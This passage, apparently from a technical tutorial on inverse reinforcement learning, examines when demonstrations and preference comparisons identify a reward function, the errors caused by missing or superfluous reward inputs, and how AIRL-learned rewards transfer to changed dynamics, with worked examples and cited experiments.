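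If a non-constant potential also has this property, the demonstrations do not determine the reward up to a constant. Where that potential is highest, the reward changes by at least (1 − γ) times the highest potential, and where it is lowest, by at most (1 − γ) times the lowest. The change therefore differs between states, so a second reward that differs from the first by more than a constant also fits the demonstrations.

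Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent condition that a computer can check. Each action's transition probabilities form a matrix. If we subtract every other action's matrix from the first action's and stack the differences, the result must have rank |S| − 1, meaning |S| − 1 independent rows. In the two-state world, "stay" minus "switch" has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is the first times −1, so the rank is 1, as two states require.

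Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in estimated probabilities. Passing the test may also mean little when actions have only a weak effect. If each action in the two-state world works 51% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the rank and the reward gap are both still 1, but the expert now tries for state 1 with probability 0.5045. An engineer who measures 0.50 infers a gap of 0, and one who measures 0.51 infers a gap of 2.2. In the original world, measuring 0.72 instead of 0.711 gives an inferred gap of 1.05.

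### Linked successors

For deterministic dynamics, you can check the condition from a diagram of the environment alone. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. Fu and colleagues call an environment decomposable if all its states are linked.

This works because if one action leads from s to x and another leads from s to y, equal expected potentials mean Φ(x) = Φ(y). Two such states x and y are linked, and when these links connect all states, the potential must be constant. In the two-state world, both states are one step away from state 0, so they are linked. Fu and colleagues mention that a broad class of environments passes, namely those in which the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

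Demonstrations don't always show how the rewards of different states compare. Suppose a courier spends every morning at one of two depots and every afternoon at one of two customers, and always chooses freely where to go next. The courier's choices show which depot is better and which customer is better, but not whether the courier would rather be at a depot or with a customer, because the courier never has that choice. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an engineer can add 0.9 to the reward of both depots and subtract 1 from that of both customers without changing the courier's best choices, because each gain of 0.9 in the morning cancels against a discounted loss of 0.9 × 1 in the afternoon. If the courier could also wait at a depot for the afternoon, the courier would have to choose between a depot and a customer, and the ambiguity would disappear.

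The same thing happens when a designer includes the last step in the state to write a state-action reward as a state-only one. In the two-state world this produces four states. From the original state 0, the agent can reach "in 0, having stayed" and "in 1, having switched", and from the original state 1 it can reach the other two. The two pairs aren't linked, so two dimensions remain free, as many as with R(s,a), and renaming the inputs has added no information.

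With random dynamics, linked states are necessary but not sufficient. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives an extreme counterexample with only one action, where every state may be linked but the expert never makes a choice. A lottery is a less extreme example. In each of three states, one action leads to state 0 and the other leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. All three states are linked, but adding 1 to the reward of state 1 and subtracting 1 from that of state 2 doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the agent can't choose one without an equal chance of getting the other. The paper proves that linking is enough if each state offers as many actions with independent outcome probabilities as there are possible next states. The lottery doesn't meet this condition because it has only two such actions and three possible next states.

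Most realistic environments probably also fail the exact condition because parts of them, such as weather, customer demand and stock prices, often change regardless of what the agent does. A potential that depends only on the weather has the same expected value after every action, so the engineer can add any amount to the reward for rainy days without changing the policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that for state-action rewards, no number of experts in different environments resolves this ambiguity. The ambiguity causes little trouble as long as the agent cannot influence the weather.

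### What a next-state input adds

R(s,a,s') has all the ambiguity of R(s,a) and more. Skalse and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy determines a transition reward only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution can change the rewards for different next states as long as each action's average reward stays the same, and it can assign any reward to impossible transitions. An engineer therefore can't tell from the cliff walker's choices whether the penalty for a fall is 10 or only 1.

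The record contains the falls, but the expert chose the action before knowing its outcome. A choice is evidence about the options the expert had, and the expert could choose the action but not whether a fall followed.

| Form | Free dimensions | With 16 states and 4 actions | In the two-state world |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s), if the rank condition holds | the constant | 1 of 16 | 1 of 2 |
| R(s,a) | one potential per state | 16 of 64 | 2 of 4 |
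| R(s,a,s') | potentials and S'-redistribution | 976 of 1,024 | 6 of 8 |

In the row for transition rewards, 960 of the 976 dimensions come from redistribution and 16 from shaping. The two-state world is deterministic, so redistribution affects only its four impossible transitions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* remarks that earlier analyses missed redistribution because they assumed a reward without the next state as an input. That assumption rules out redistribution by definition, but it still allows shaping in a deterministic environment, where the state and action determine the next state and a state-action reward can therefore include any shaping term.

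### What comparisons reveal

Comparisons between clips can reveal much more than demonstrations. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one clip to another equal the difference between their total rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider the ideal case in which people compare all possible clips of any length, including empty clips with no steps. The log-odds of preferring a one-step clip to an empty one equal that step's reward. Unlimited data of this kind therefore determine even a transition reward completely, except on impossible transitions.

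Redistribution is no longer a problem because the person comparing clips sees how each step turned out. A clip of a fall and a clip of a safe step along the same edge have the same state and action, and the preference between them shows how bad the fall is. Comparisons also separate rewards that demonstrations can't. For example, with the true reward, people prefer a clip of staying in state 1 to a clip of switching from state 0 with probability 0.73. With log π as the reward, both clips earn −0.341, so the predicted probability is 0.5.

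Real comparisons reveal less about the reward. Nobody asks people to compare a clip with nothing, and if all clips are equally long, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the comparisons. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work, but the courier example shows that these limits can hide more than a constant. If every clip lasts exactly two steps, each contains one depot and one customer, so adding 1 to the reward for depots and subtracting 1 from the reward for customers leaves every total the same. Clips of one or three steps would reveal the difference.

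Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons of whole runs from the environment's starting states again cannot detect potential shaping, provided that the potential is equal in all starting states. The shaping terms cancel along each run, as they do for the expert, leaving the same amount in both runs. In the two-state world, the potential of state 1 is again undetermined if every run begins in state 0, but only the constant is undetermined if runs can begin in either state. For a state-action reward, short clips from many places are therefore more informative than complete episodes from a single start.

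These results also depend on people making mistakes in a particular way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people err more often when two clips are close in value, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. Someone who never made mistakes would reveal only the order. Suppose such a person ranks single steps near the cliff, with a safe step above the detour and the detour above a fall. If the safe step is worth 0 and the detour −2, a fall could be worth −10 or −30. At a 10% risk of falling, the edge is then worth −1 on average in the first case, so the agent should take it, and −3 in the second, so the agent should take the detour. Skalse and colleagues note that asking people to choose between gambles would recover relative sizes without relying on their mistakes. If real errors come from haste or inattention instead, treating them as evidence of small differences in value will give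 the wrong sizes however much data there is.

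## Errors from a missing input and from a superfluous one

If a reward model lacks an input that the objective depends on, its estimates are biased, meaning that they stay wrong however long the record is. If it has an input that the objective doesn't depend on, it has more to estimate, so chance patterns in a finite record affect its estimates more. Statisticians call this sensitivity to chance "variance".

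*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that limiting a learner to a smaller set of rewards never increases the ambiguity, as long as the set contains the true reward. Changing the two-state world slightly shows what can happen when the true reward is outside the set.

### A switching cost that R(s) can't express

Suppose the expert also loses 0.5 every time it switches, in either direction. The Q-values become

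- Q(0,stay) = 0.9 V(0)
- Q(0,switch) = −0.5 + 0.9 V(1)
- Q(1,stay) = 1 + 0.9 V(1)
- Q(1,switch) = 0.5 + 0.9 V(0)

Write D for V(1) − V(0). The log-odds of heading for state 1 are then 0.9D − 0.5 from state 0 and 0.9D + 0.5 from state 1. Taking the softened maximum in each state and subtracting one from the other gives

D = 1 + log [(exp(0.9D) + exp(−0.5)) / (1 + exp(0.9D − 0.5))].

Iterating the equation a few times from D = 1 gives D = 1.251. The log-odds are therefore 0.626 from state 0 and 1.626 from state 1, and the probabilities are 0.652 and 0.836.

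An engineer now fits a state-only reward to this expert's record by maximum likelihood. Under any such reward, the log-odds from both states are 0.9 times the reward gap, so the model has only one probability to adjust. The best fit sets that probability to the share of all moves that lead to state 1.

In the long run, the expert enters state 1 as often as it leaves. If it spends a share m of its time there, then (1 − m) × 0.652 = m × 0.164, so m = 0.7986. This is also the share of moves that lead to state 1. The fitted log-odds are therefore log(0.7986 / 0.2014) = 1.377, and the fitted gap is 1.377 / 0.9 = 1.53, compared with a true gap of 1.

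The expert rarely leaves state 1, partly because leaving carries a penalty. A state-only model can account for this only by giving state 1 a higher reward. The size of the error also depends on which states the moves in the data start from. The fitted gap would be 1.18 with equally many moves from each state, 0.70 with moves from state 0 alone, and 1.81 with moves from state 1 alone.

This error may do no harm while the task stays the same, since an agent that maximises the fitted reward still moves to state 1 and stays there. But suppose the owner subtracts 1.2 from the reward for every step in state 1. The true reward there falls to −0.2, and the agent should take the 0.5 penalty once and leave. Under the fitted reward, state 1 still seems to earn 0.33 a step, so the agent stays.

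The unequal log-odds are evidence against the state-only assumption. A wrong discount or temperature can't explain them, because either would change both log-odds equally. A wrong model of the expert could explain them, because an expert who tends to repeat the last move out of habit would leave a similar record. A short record may not show the difference clearly. Of 100 moves, only about 20 start in state 0, so the difference between 0.652 and 0.836 is about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 400 moves, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors.

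### When leaving out a real effect helps

The standard error of the fitted gap (the typical size of its chance error) is about 0.33 with 100 moves and about 0.03 with 10,000. The bias is 0.53 in both cases.

Suppose the engineer adds one parameter to the state-only model, a penalty for switching in either direction, but the true penalty is zero. With 100 moves, the extra parameter raises the standard error of the estimated gap by about a third, from 0.25 to about 0.33.

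With 100 moves, the state-only model gives the smaller typical error as long as the true switching cost is below about 0.2. With 10,000 moves, the break-even point falls to about 0.02. An engineer with little data may therefore do better to leave out a small effect, even one that is certainly real.

A full state-action table adds far more than one number: in the environment with 16 states and 4 actions, it adds 48.

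### Coverage

If 1,000 steps in that environment were spread as evenly as possible, the record would contain about 62 examples of each state and 16 of each state-action pair, but only one of each combination of state, action and next state. Real records are much less even. In the original two-state world at a temperature of 0.1, the expert leaves state 1 about once in 8,100 opportunities, so a record of 1,000 steps probably contains no example of it leaving.

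Coverage is how fully the data include the inputs that the learned reward will later receive. A state-only model has a reward for leaving state 1 even if the data never show it, because leaving and staying share an entry. A state-action table has no value for leaving in that case. A neural network with the same inputs outputs whatever value its weights happen to produce, and an agent that maximises the learned reward will seek out the unseen inputs where this value is high.

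Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coefficient that measures how poorly a fixed dataset, used to learn state-action rewards, covers a given policy. For each pair of state and action at each time step, they divide how often the policy visits the pair by how often it appears in the data. They then add up the ratios and divide by the number of states times the number of time steps. The coefficient is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data never include. The number of recorded episodes their method needs grows in proportion to the coefficient, so a dataset large enough to judge the expert's own policy can be far too small to judge one that behaves differently.

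Their algorithm also subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of each pair, with larger penalties for pairs that are rare in the data. With high probability, the penalized estimate never exceeds the reward it approximates. If the estimate is also accurate for some near-optimal policy, an agent trained on it does nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

### What the bounds on data requirements measure

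Researchers have also asked how the amount of data must grow with the size of the environment. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved an upper bound for state-only rewards, and Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added a lower one. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved upper and lower bounds for state-action rewards that agree up to logarithmic factors. All three papers assume an expert who takes only optimal actions. With S states and A actions, the bounds grow as follows:

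| Bound | Reward | What the learner must find | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio, upper | state-only | one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal | S² log(SA) / β² |
| Komanduru and Honorio, lower | state-only | one such reward, with two actions | S log S |
| Metelli and colleagues, both | state-action | every such reward, each to within ε | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

In the first row, β is the margin by which the expert's action beats every alternative, under a reward whose absolute values add up to 1. As β shrinks to zero, the bound grows without limit. The full formula also contains a factor 1/α, where α is a minimum probability of reaching each state in one step. With S states, α can't exceed 1/S, so with this factor the bound grows at least as fast as S³ log(SA).

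For the lower bound, Komanduru and Honorio built a family of problems with two actions. One action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other has slightly unequal probabilities that vary from problem to problem. Each problem has a reward that makes the expert's action best in that problem but in none of the others, so the learner needs enough samples to tell which problem it faces.

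In the last row, H is the number of time steps in an episode and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The learner can query a simulator in any state, with any action, at any time step. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. Zhao and colleagues object that this measure requires accuracy even in states that no policy can reach, and so doesn't suit learning from a recorded dataset.

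A designer can't use these bounds to work out how much additional data an action input requires, because finding one suitable reward is a different task from finding all of them. By the standard of the first two rows, a state-action reward is the easier one to find. A reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other is enough. Finding it takes one demonstration in each state and no knowledge of the dynamics, but it only rewards the agent for copying the expert.

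Metelli and colleagues also found that using fewer inputs doesn't always make the inferred rewards less sensitive to error. Suppose action a leads to the left room with probability 0.51 and to the right room otherwise, while action b leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert always chooses a. Under a state-only reward, the left room must then be worth at least as much as the right one. An engineer who measures 0.49 instead of 0.51 concludes the opposite. With a state-action reward, a tiny change to the immediate reward of a can offset the same error, so the set of rewards that fit the expert's behavior hardly changes.

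### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

A reward model fitted to comparisons can reduce its error by using any feature that tends to differ between preferred and rejected clips, whether or not people care about that feature. Researchers call this causal confusion. The feature may predict preferences well in the training data, but an agent can often increase it without doing anything that people want.

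Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the effect systematically in simulated robot tasks. They labelled the comparisons using each task's known true reward, so the labels in the main experiment contained no human error. To get trajectories of varying quality, they replaced between none and all of a trained policy's actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories and 52,326 pairs. They fitted a state-action reward network to the pairs, trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and scored the policy by the true reward.

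| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies went wrong because the learned reward gave higher values to the wrong behaviour, not because they failed to maximise it. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 on the learned reward, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

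The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. Its reward network received 13 numbers, of which five affect the true reward. Three of these give the distance to the target along each axis, and two give the torques. The other eight include the joint speeds. High speed accompanied high reward slightly more often than not in the training data, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. The robot earned a large reward despite this small weight by spinning much faster than in any training clip. When Tien and colleagues removed the eight irrelevant inputs step by step, performance rose almost linearly, while accuracy on the test pairs improved only slightly.

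Removing inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the feature that caused the error was relevant to the task. Nearly all training clips show the spoon approaching the mouth from the front, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position (positive in front of the face and negative behind it) rank the clips in the same way. The network learned to give more reward for a lower signed difference, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head earned even more reward than feeding the patient. The training data had too few clips from behind the head, and only more of them could have corrected the error.

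Including the action as an input caused errors in the scratching task, even though the true reward penalizes large actions. The learned reward instead gave positive weight to two joint movements, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. An engineer who includes the action to penalize effort also lets the network reward particular movements.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies that didn't work. They penalized the agent for straying from the training data, but this made performance worse because the agent exploited the penalty too. They also collected new comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds, following Christiano and colleagues' procedure, but performance remained poor.

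More data doesn't help much if every comparison contains the same coincidence. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a simulated robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. When the researchers swapped the colours, a standard model's accuracy fell from 98% to 54%. With camera images as input, it fell from 83% to 17%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. For the standard methods, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 made little difference.

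Tasks with a different coincidence did help. Training one image-based model on four tasks, in two of which the larger cube was blue, raised the 17% to 53%. Adding a stated reason, "the cube is larger", to each comparison raised it to 96%. The method turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal representation and requires the preference to depend on the part of the representation along that direction. Even with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, a two-task model without images reached 78% after the swap. A program generated the reasons, and people's reasons would probably be less consistent.

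Language models have the same weakness. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data of a dialogue dataset. In the test data, 30% of each had the phrase. A standard reward model ranked 59.2% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. Their own model splits its internal representation in two and computes the reward from only one part, and its accuracy fell by 1.7 points. It isn't obvious why this works so well, since the phrase did predict preferences in training and nothing in the method marks it as irrelevant.

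Sometimes there is no separate input to remove. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested whether a model could find the odd one out among five foods. If every training example contains four fruits and one other food, the rule "pick the one that isn't a fruit" is always right. On other categories, models trained this way often did no better than chance, probably because they had learned such a rule.

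### When the model can't see what people care about

Leaving out an input can also make a reward model misuse the inputs it still has. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward had led to 97.3% success, Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the reward model's inputs, and success dropped to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

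The network accounted for preferences that depended on the food by putting more weight on the position of the spoon, one joint angle and two components of the action. Similarly, the state-only model in the two-state world accounted for the switching cost by exaggerating the value of state 1.

When trained on the true reward, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view, so it didn't need to see the food. A designer therefore can't assume that observations good enough for acting are also good enough for learning the reward.

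### Inputs that carry the cause directly

Some additional inputs make the reward easier to learn. In the scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received the positions and forces from the current and previous steps, which are enough to determine whether a scratch counts. It still failed to learn this when Tien and colleagues gave it more data, a larger network and perfect labels, and removed the irrelevant inputs. Performance improved dramatically when they added a single input that records whether the robot has just made a valid scratch.

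The two-state world with a switching cost shows why such an input can help. Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With the current state and a flag for switching as inputs, weights of 1 and −0.5 and a constant of 0 reproduce the reward exactly. No weights work if the inputs are the current state and the next state. The reward is 0 for staying in state 0 and −0.5 for moving from there to state 1, so the constant must be 0 and the weight on the next state −0.5. Moving from state 1 to state 0 earns 0.5, so the weight on the current state must be 0.5. The model then predicts 0 for staying in state 1, where the reward is 1. A neural network could learn the right combination from the two states, but it would need enough examples of all four moves, and it might instead learn a simpler pattern that fits most of the data.

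Results on the running robot HalfCheetah, whose reward depends almost entirely on the forward velocity in its observation, support the same conclusion. With 52,326 comparisons, Tien and colleagues' learned reward correctly ranked a good policy above the policy trained on that learned reward, which it had failed to do in the other tasks. With only 780 comparisons, it still preferred the worse policy, so even when an input directly measures the cause of the reward, the model needs enough data to distinguish it from the other inputs.

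An input like the scratch indicator also moves part of the work back to the designer, who has to know what counts as a scratch and write a reliable test for it. This may be feasible for one important event even if writing the whole reward by hand isn't. In the scratching task, adding the indicator helped where more data and a larger network had not.

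## Using the reward where the dynamics differ

Two rewards that explain an expert equally well in one environment can train very different agents in another. One small change to the two-state world is enough to show this.

### Exchanging the two actions

Suppose someone rewires the two-state world so that "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "switch" leaves it where it is. A step still earns 1 if it begins in state 1. An engineer has a long record of the expert's behavior from before the change and wants to train a soft-optimal agent for the rewired world.

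One reward that fits the record is log π(a|s). It makes both states equally good, even after the rewiring, so the agent still chooses each action as often as the expert did. With probability 0.711, it picks "switch" in state 0, which now keeps it there, and "stay" in state 1, which now moves it to state 0. It therefore spends 28.9% of its time in state 1, the same as if the engineer had copied the old policy.

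An agent trained on the recovered state-only reward must relearn which action leads to which state. It then moves to state 1 with probability 0.711 from either state and spends 71.1% of its time there. The contrast is sharper for agents that maximise reward without an entropy bonus. Such an agent goes to state 1 and stays there when trained on R(s), but when trained on log π it reaches state 0 within one step and never leaves.

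Up to a constant, log π is the true reward after potential shaping with a potential of −1 for state 1 and 0 for state 0. Any other potential φ for state 1 gives a state-action reward that fits the old record just as well. In the rewired world, the log-odds of heading for state 1 are then 0.9 + 1.8φ:

| Potential φ of state 1 | Log-odds of heading for state 1 | Time in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (log π) | −0.9 | 28.9% |
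| −0.5 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0 (true reward) | 0.9 | 71.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 93.7% |

The errors arise because the table stores the shaping term under the action. "Switch" in state 0 used to lead to state 1, so the table subtracts 0.9φ for that action, even when it now leads somewhere else. A transition reward can apply the same term to the state that follows. The terms then cancel along every path, old or new, and the agent returns to 71.1%.

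Small changes in the dynamics can also be enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, the learned reward can be as far from the true one as the paper's distance measure allows, even if the new dynamics are nearly the same as the old. A small change in the discount can do the same. In the two-state world, suppose each action now has the opposite of its old effect 1% of the time. The log-odds of trying for state 1 are then 0.882 − 0.018φ. With log π this is 0.900 instead of the correct 0.882, which hardly matters. But a potential of 100 also fits the old record, and it makes the log-odds −0.918, so the agent now usually tries for state 0. An engineer might reasonably assume, though, that rewards aren't that large.

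### Action costs that do transfer

A true action cost is as valid in a new environment as a true state reward. Suppose the "switch" button is stiff, and pressing it has a cost of 0.5. In the rewired world, an agent has to press it on every step to remain in state 1, which nets 0.5 a step, for a return of 5. If the agent presses "stay" every time, it alternates between the states and earns 1 on every second step at no cost. Its return from state 1 is then 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so alternating is best. A designer who knows the cost can include it in R(s,a) and get this behaviour, while a state-only reward would keep the agent in state 1.

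The cost is hard to learn from one environment. Shaping with φ = −0.56 makes the button free in state 0 and raises its cost to 1 in state 1, without changing the expert's behaviour in the old world. The engineer also cannot tell whether the cost comes from pressing the button or from changing state, because in the old world these always happened together. The two explanations imply different behaviour after the rewiring. If the 0.5 is the cost of changing state, the agent should remain in state 1.

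Restricting the reward to the state avoids this ambiguity in a suitable environment, but it rules out action costs altogether.

### How adversarial inverse reinforcement learning works

Fu and colleagues built this restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method behind their random-environment results. AIRL trains an agent and a classifier against each other. The classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the agent:

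D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,s') / [exp f(s,s') + π(a|s)].

Here π is the agent's current policy, and f is a learned score with a fixed structure:

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is meant to become the reward. The other two terms are potential shaping with −h as the potential, and they are meant to absorb whatever shaping the classifier needs, so that g doesn't have to include it.

The agent's policy appears in D because an action can be common in the agent's steps merely because the agent already favours it. Dividing D by 1 − D and taking the logarithm gives

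log [D / (1 − D)] = f(s,s') − log π(a|s),

so a step looks expert-like if its score is high compared with how readily the agent takes that action. Training repeats three operations:

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy.
2. Logistic regression adjusts g and h to raise D on the expert's steps and lower it on the agent's.
3. The agent receives f − log π as its reward, and any reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy. The −log π part acts as the entropy bonus.

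In the two-state world, suppose the score is already right but the agent still chooses at random. For a step towards state 1, D is 0.711 / (0.711 + 0.5) = 0.59 and the agent's reward is 0.35. For a step towards state 0, D is 0.37 and the reward is −0.55. The agent shifts towards state 1, which makes its steps harder to distinguish from the expert's.

If the agent matches the expert, the best classifier always outputs 0.5, so exp f must equal π, which means f equals log π. Kang points out that this is nothing new, since an engineer could estimate log π by counting the expert's choices. AIRL's contribution is to split f into g and h. With the true reward as g and the expert's value function as h, the score for moving from state 0 to state 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.341, which is log 0.711, as it should be. The engineer then discards h and trains a new agent on g.

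If g could also depend on the action, the split would be arbitrary, and g could equal log π, the reward that failed after the rewiring.

### Two theorems about transfer

Fu and colleagues support the restriction with two theorems that apply when the true reward depends only on the state. They call a learned reward "disentangled" if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set.

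Their first theorem assumes that all states are linked. Any state-only reward that produces the expert's policy in one such environment then equals the true reward up to a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics. When the dynamics are random, having all states linked isn't enough to guarantee this, as the lottery example showed.

Conversely, the other theorem shows that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. The proof uses an agent that starts in state S, where action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. Both states lead back to S, and the agent earns 1 when it returns from A and −1 when it returns from B. A state-action reward that gives 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b and nothing for returning trains the same policy. If the dynamics change so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the state-action reward still trains the agent to choose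 a, so it keeps going to B and earns −1 under the original reward each time it returns.

The example proves that a reward with the action as an input can fail, but the theorem is too strong as worded. The true reward plus γh(s') − h(s), where s' is the state that actually follows, has the next state as an input and still produces the right policy under all dynamics. AIRL's own score f has this form when g is correct. The theorem also doesn't apply when the true reward penalizes actions, since it assumes no such penalties.

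### The experiments of 2017

Fu and colleagues then trained new agents in their random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, using new transition probabilities. Agents trained on the state-only reward learned an optimal policy, while those trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

They also ran two larger transfer tests in simulation. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training it has to go around a wall on the left, and in the test it has to go around on the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and for the test the researchers disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The table gives mean returns over five runs, where higher is better:

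| Method | State-only reward? | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | No | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | Yes | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | No | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | Yes | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, copied policy | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories. It did poorly even when the environment didn't change, so its two rows are little evidence about the choice of inputs. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) uses a classifier to copy the expert's policy and doesn't try to recover a reward.

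The fairest comparison is between the two AIRL rows. In the maze, state-only AIRL nearly matched the true reward, while the state-action reward encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked. On the disabled ant, state-only AIRL was the only learned method that moved the robot forwards. The ant turned to face the direction of travel and crawled with its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. State-only AIRL scored 130.3, only 41% of the score achieved with the true reward.

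In these continuous tasks, g was a linear function of its inputs, while h was a neural network with two layers. The linear form helped keep the reward simple, as did the restriction to states. A more flexible g might have transferred less well even without the action as an input.

### The cost in the original environment

When the environment stayed the same, the state-only restriction lowered AIRL's scores. On HalfCheetah, state-only AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 for state-action AIRL and 1811.2 for the expert. The differences on the other three tasks were much smaller, with the state-only version scoring about 12% less on the ordinary ant and 2% less on a swimming robot.

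Several things could explain the HalfCheetah result. The true reward includes the control cost, which a state-only reward can't express. At the default weight, this cost is at most 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps. If the 2017 version used those settings, the cost is smaller than the gap of 948. A state-action reward may also be easier to learn from, since it can reward the expert's action directly rather than the state it leads to. Tuning and chance may also have contributed, and the published figures are means of five runs with no measure of spread.

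*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) later found the opposite order on the same robot, HalfCheetah. Its method has no classifier and instead alternates between improving the policy a little and adjusting the reward so that the expert's trajectory becomes more likely. With a single expert trajectory, it scored 4,473 on HalfCheetah with a state-only reward and 4,087 with a state-action reward. The state-action reward scored 1% to 7% higher on three of the five robots. These scores aren't comparable with the 2017 ones, but they make it unlikely that a state-only reward has to do badly on HalfCheetah.

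### Later tests and criticism

Zeng and colleagues also repeated the disabled-ant test. Their state-only reward scored 187.7, compared with 130.3 for AIRL and 320.2 for the true reward, so a better training method closed some of the gap. The AIRL score in their table is exactly the 2017 figure, which they seem to have copied. They left AIRL out of their other comparison because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning.

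Other researchers had also reported poor transfer with AIRL. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the algorithm that trains the agent. They compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's steps, with SAC, which also reuses older ones. Across five pairs of mazes and ants, using PPO during reward learning and SAC to train the new agent worked best, and came close to SAC with the true reward. Transfer was poor when SAC trained the agent during reward learning.

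Their theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's actions to get one matrix P, and claim that the reward is determined up to a constant if P minus the identity matrix has rank |S| − 1. The courier who alternates between depots and customers meets this condition, but the courier's choices don't determine how depots compare with customers. Averaging over the actions discards the comparisons between actions, which are the only evidence demonstrations provide.

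Recent studies have mostly trained new agents without changing the dynamics. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) plots the reward that AIRL learned for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The reward strongly favours pushing right, and coasting is never the most rewarding action. If someone reversed the car's controls, a preference for the "push right" action would move the car the wrong way, as log π does in the rewired world.

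*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) tested learned rewards for Arctic shipping routes by freezing each reward and using it to train a new agent to reach held-out goals. Standard AIRL, with a state-only g, did best, with a success rate of 81%. A nonlinear version of AIRL and a variant that infers hidden context both reached 59%, and a random policy reached 9%. GAIL's classifier, used as a reward, reached 62%. This is surprising, because an ideal GAIL classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, which gives a new agent nothing to learn from. Presumably training stopped well short of that ideal. The study concludes that transfer depends more on the form of the reward and on stable training than on modelling the hidden context. Since the test varied the goals, it is only indirect evidence about new dynamics.

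### What recovering the true reward requires

Kang's 2026 notes give a precise list of conditions under which AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does g.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- All states are linked, and each can follow some state in one step.
- Training reaches the exact solution, in which the agent matches the expert and the score equals log π on every possible step.

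The proof compares the learned functions with the true ones. Write Δ(s) for h(s) − V(s) and δ(s) for g(s) − R(s). Since both pairs of functions give the same score, subtracting one score from the other leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every possible step. As with potentials, the links then force Δ to be the same constant c in every state, so h = V + c and g = R + (1 − γ)c.

If the states are not all linked, each separate group of linked states can have its own c. The courier could then get a g that is too high at every depot, which would do no harm until a new rule let the courier wait at one. A starting state that the agent can never re-enter causes a similar problem. Nothing fixes h there, so g can also take any value there, which matters because an agent in a new environment might be able to return to that state.

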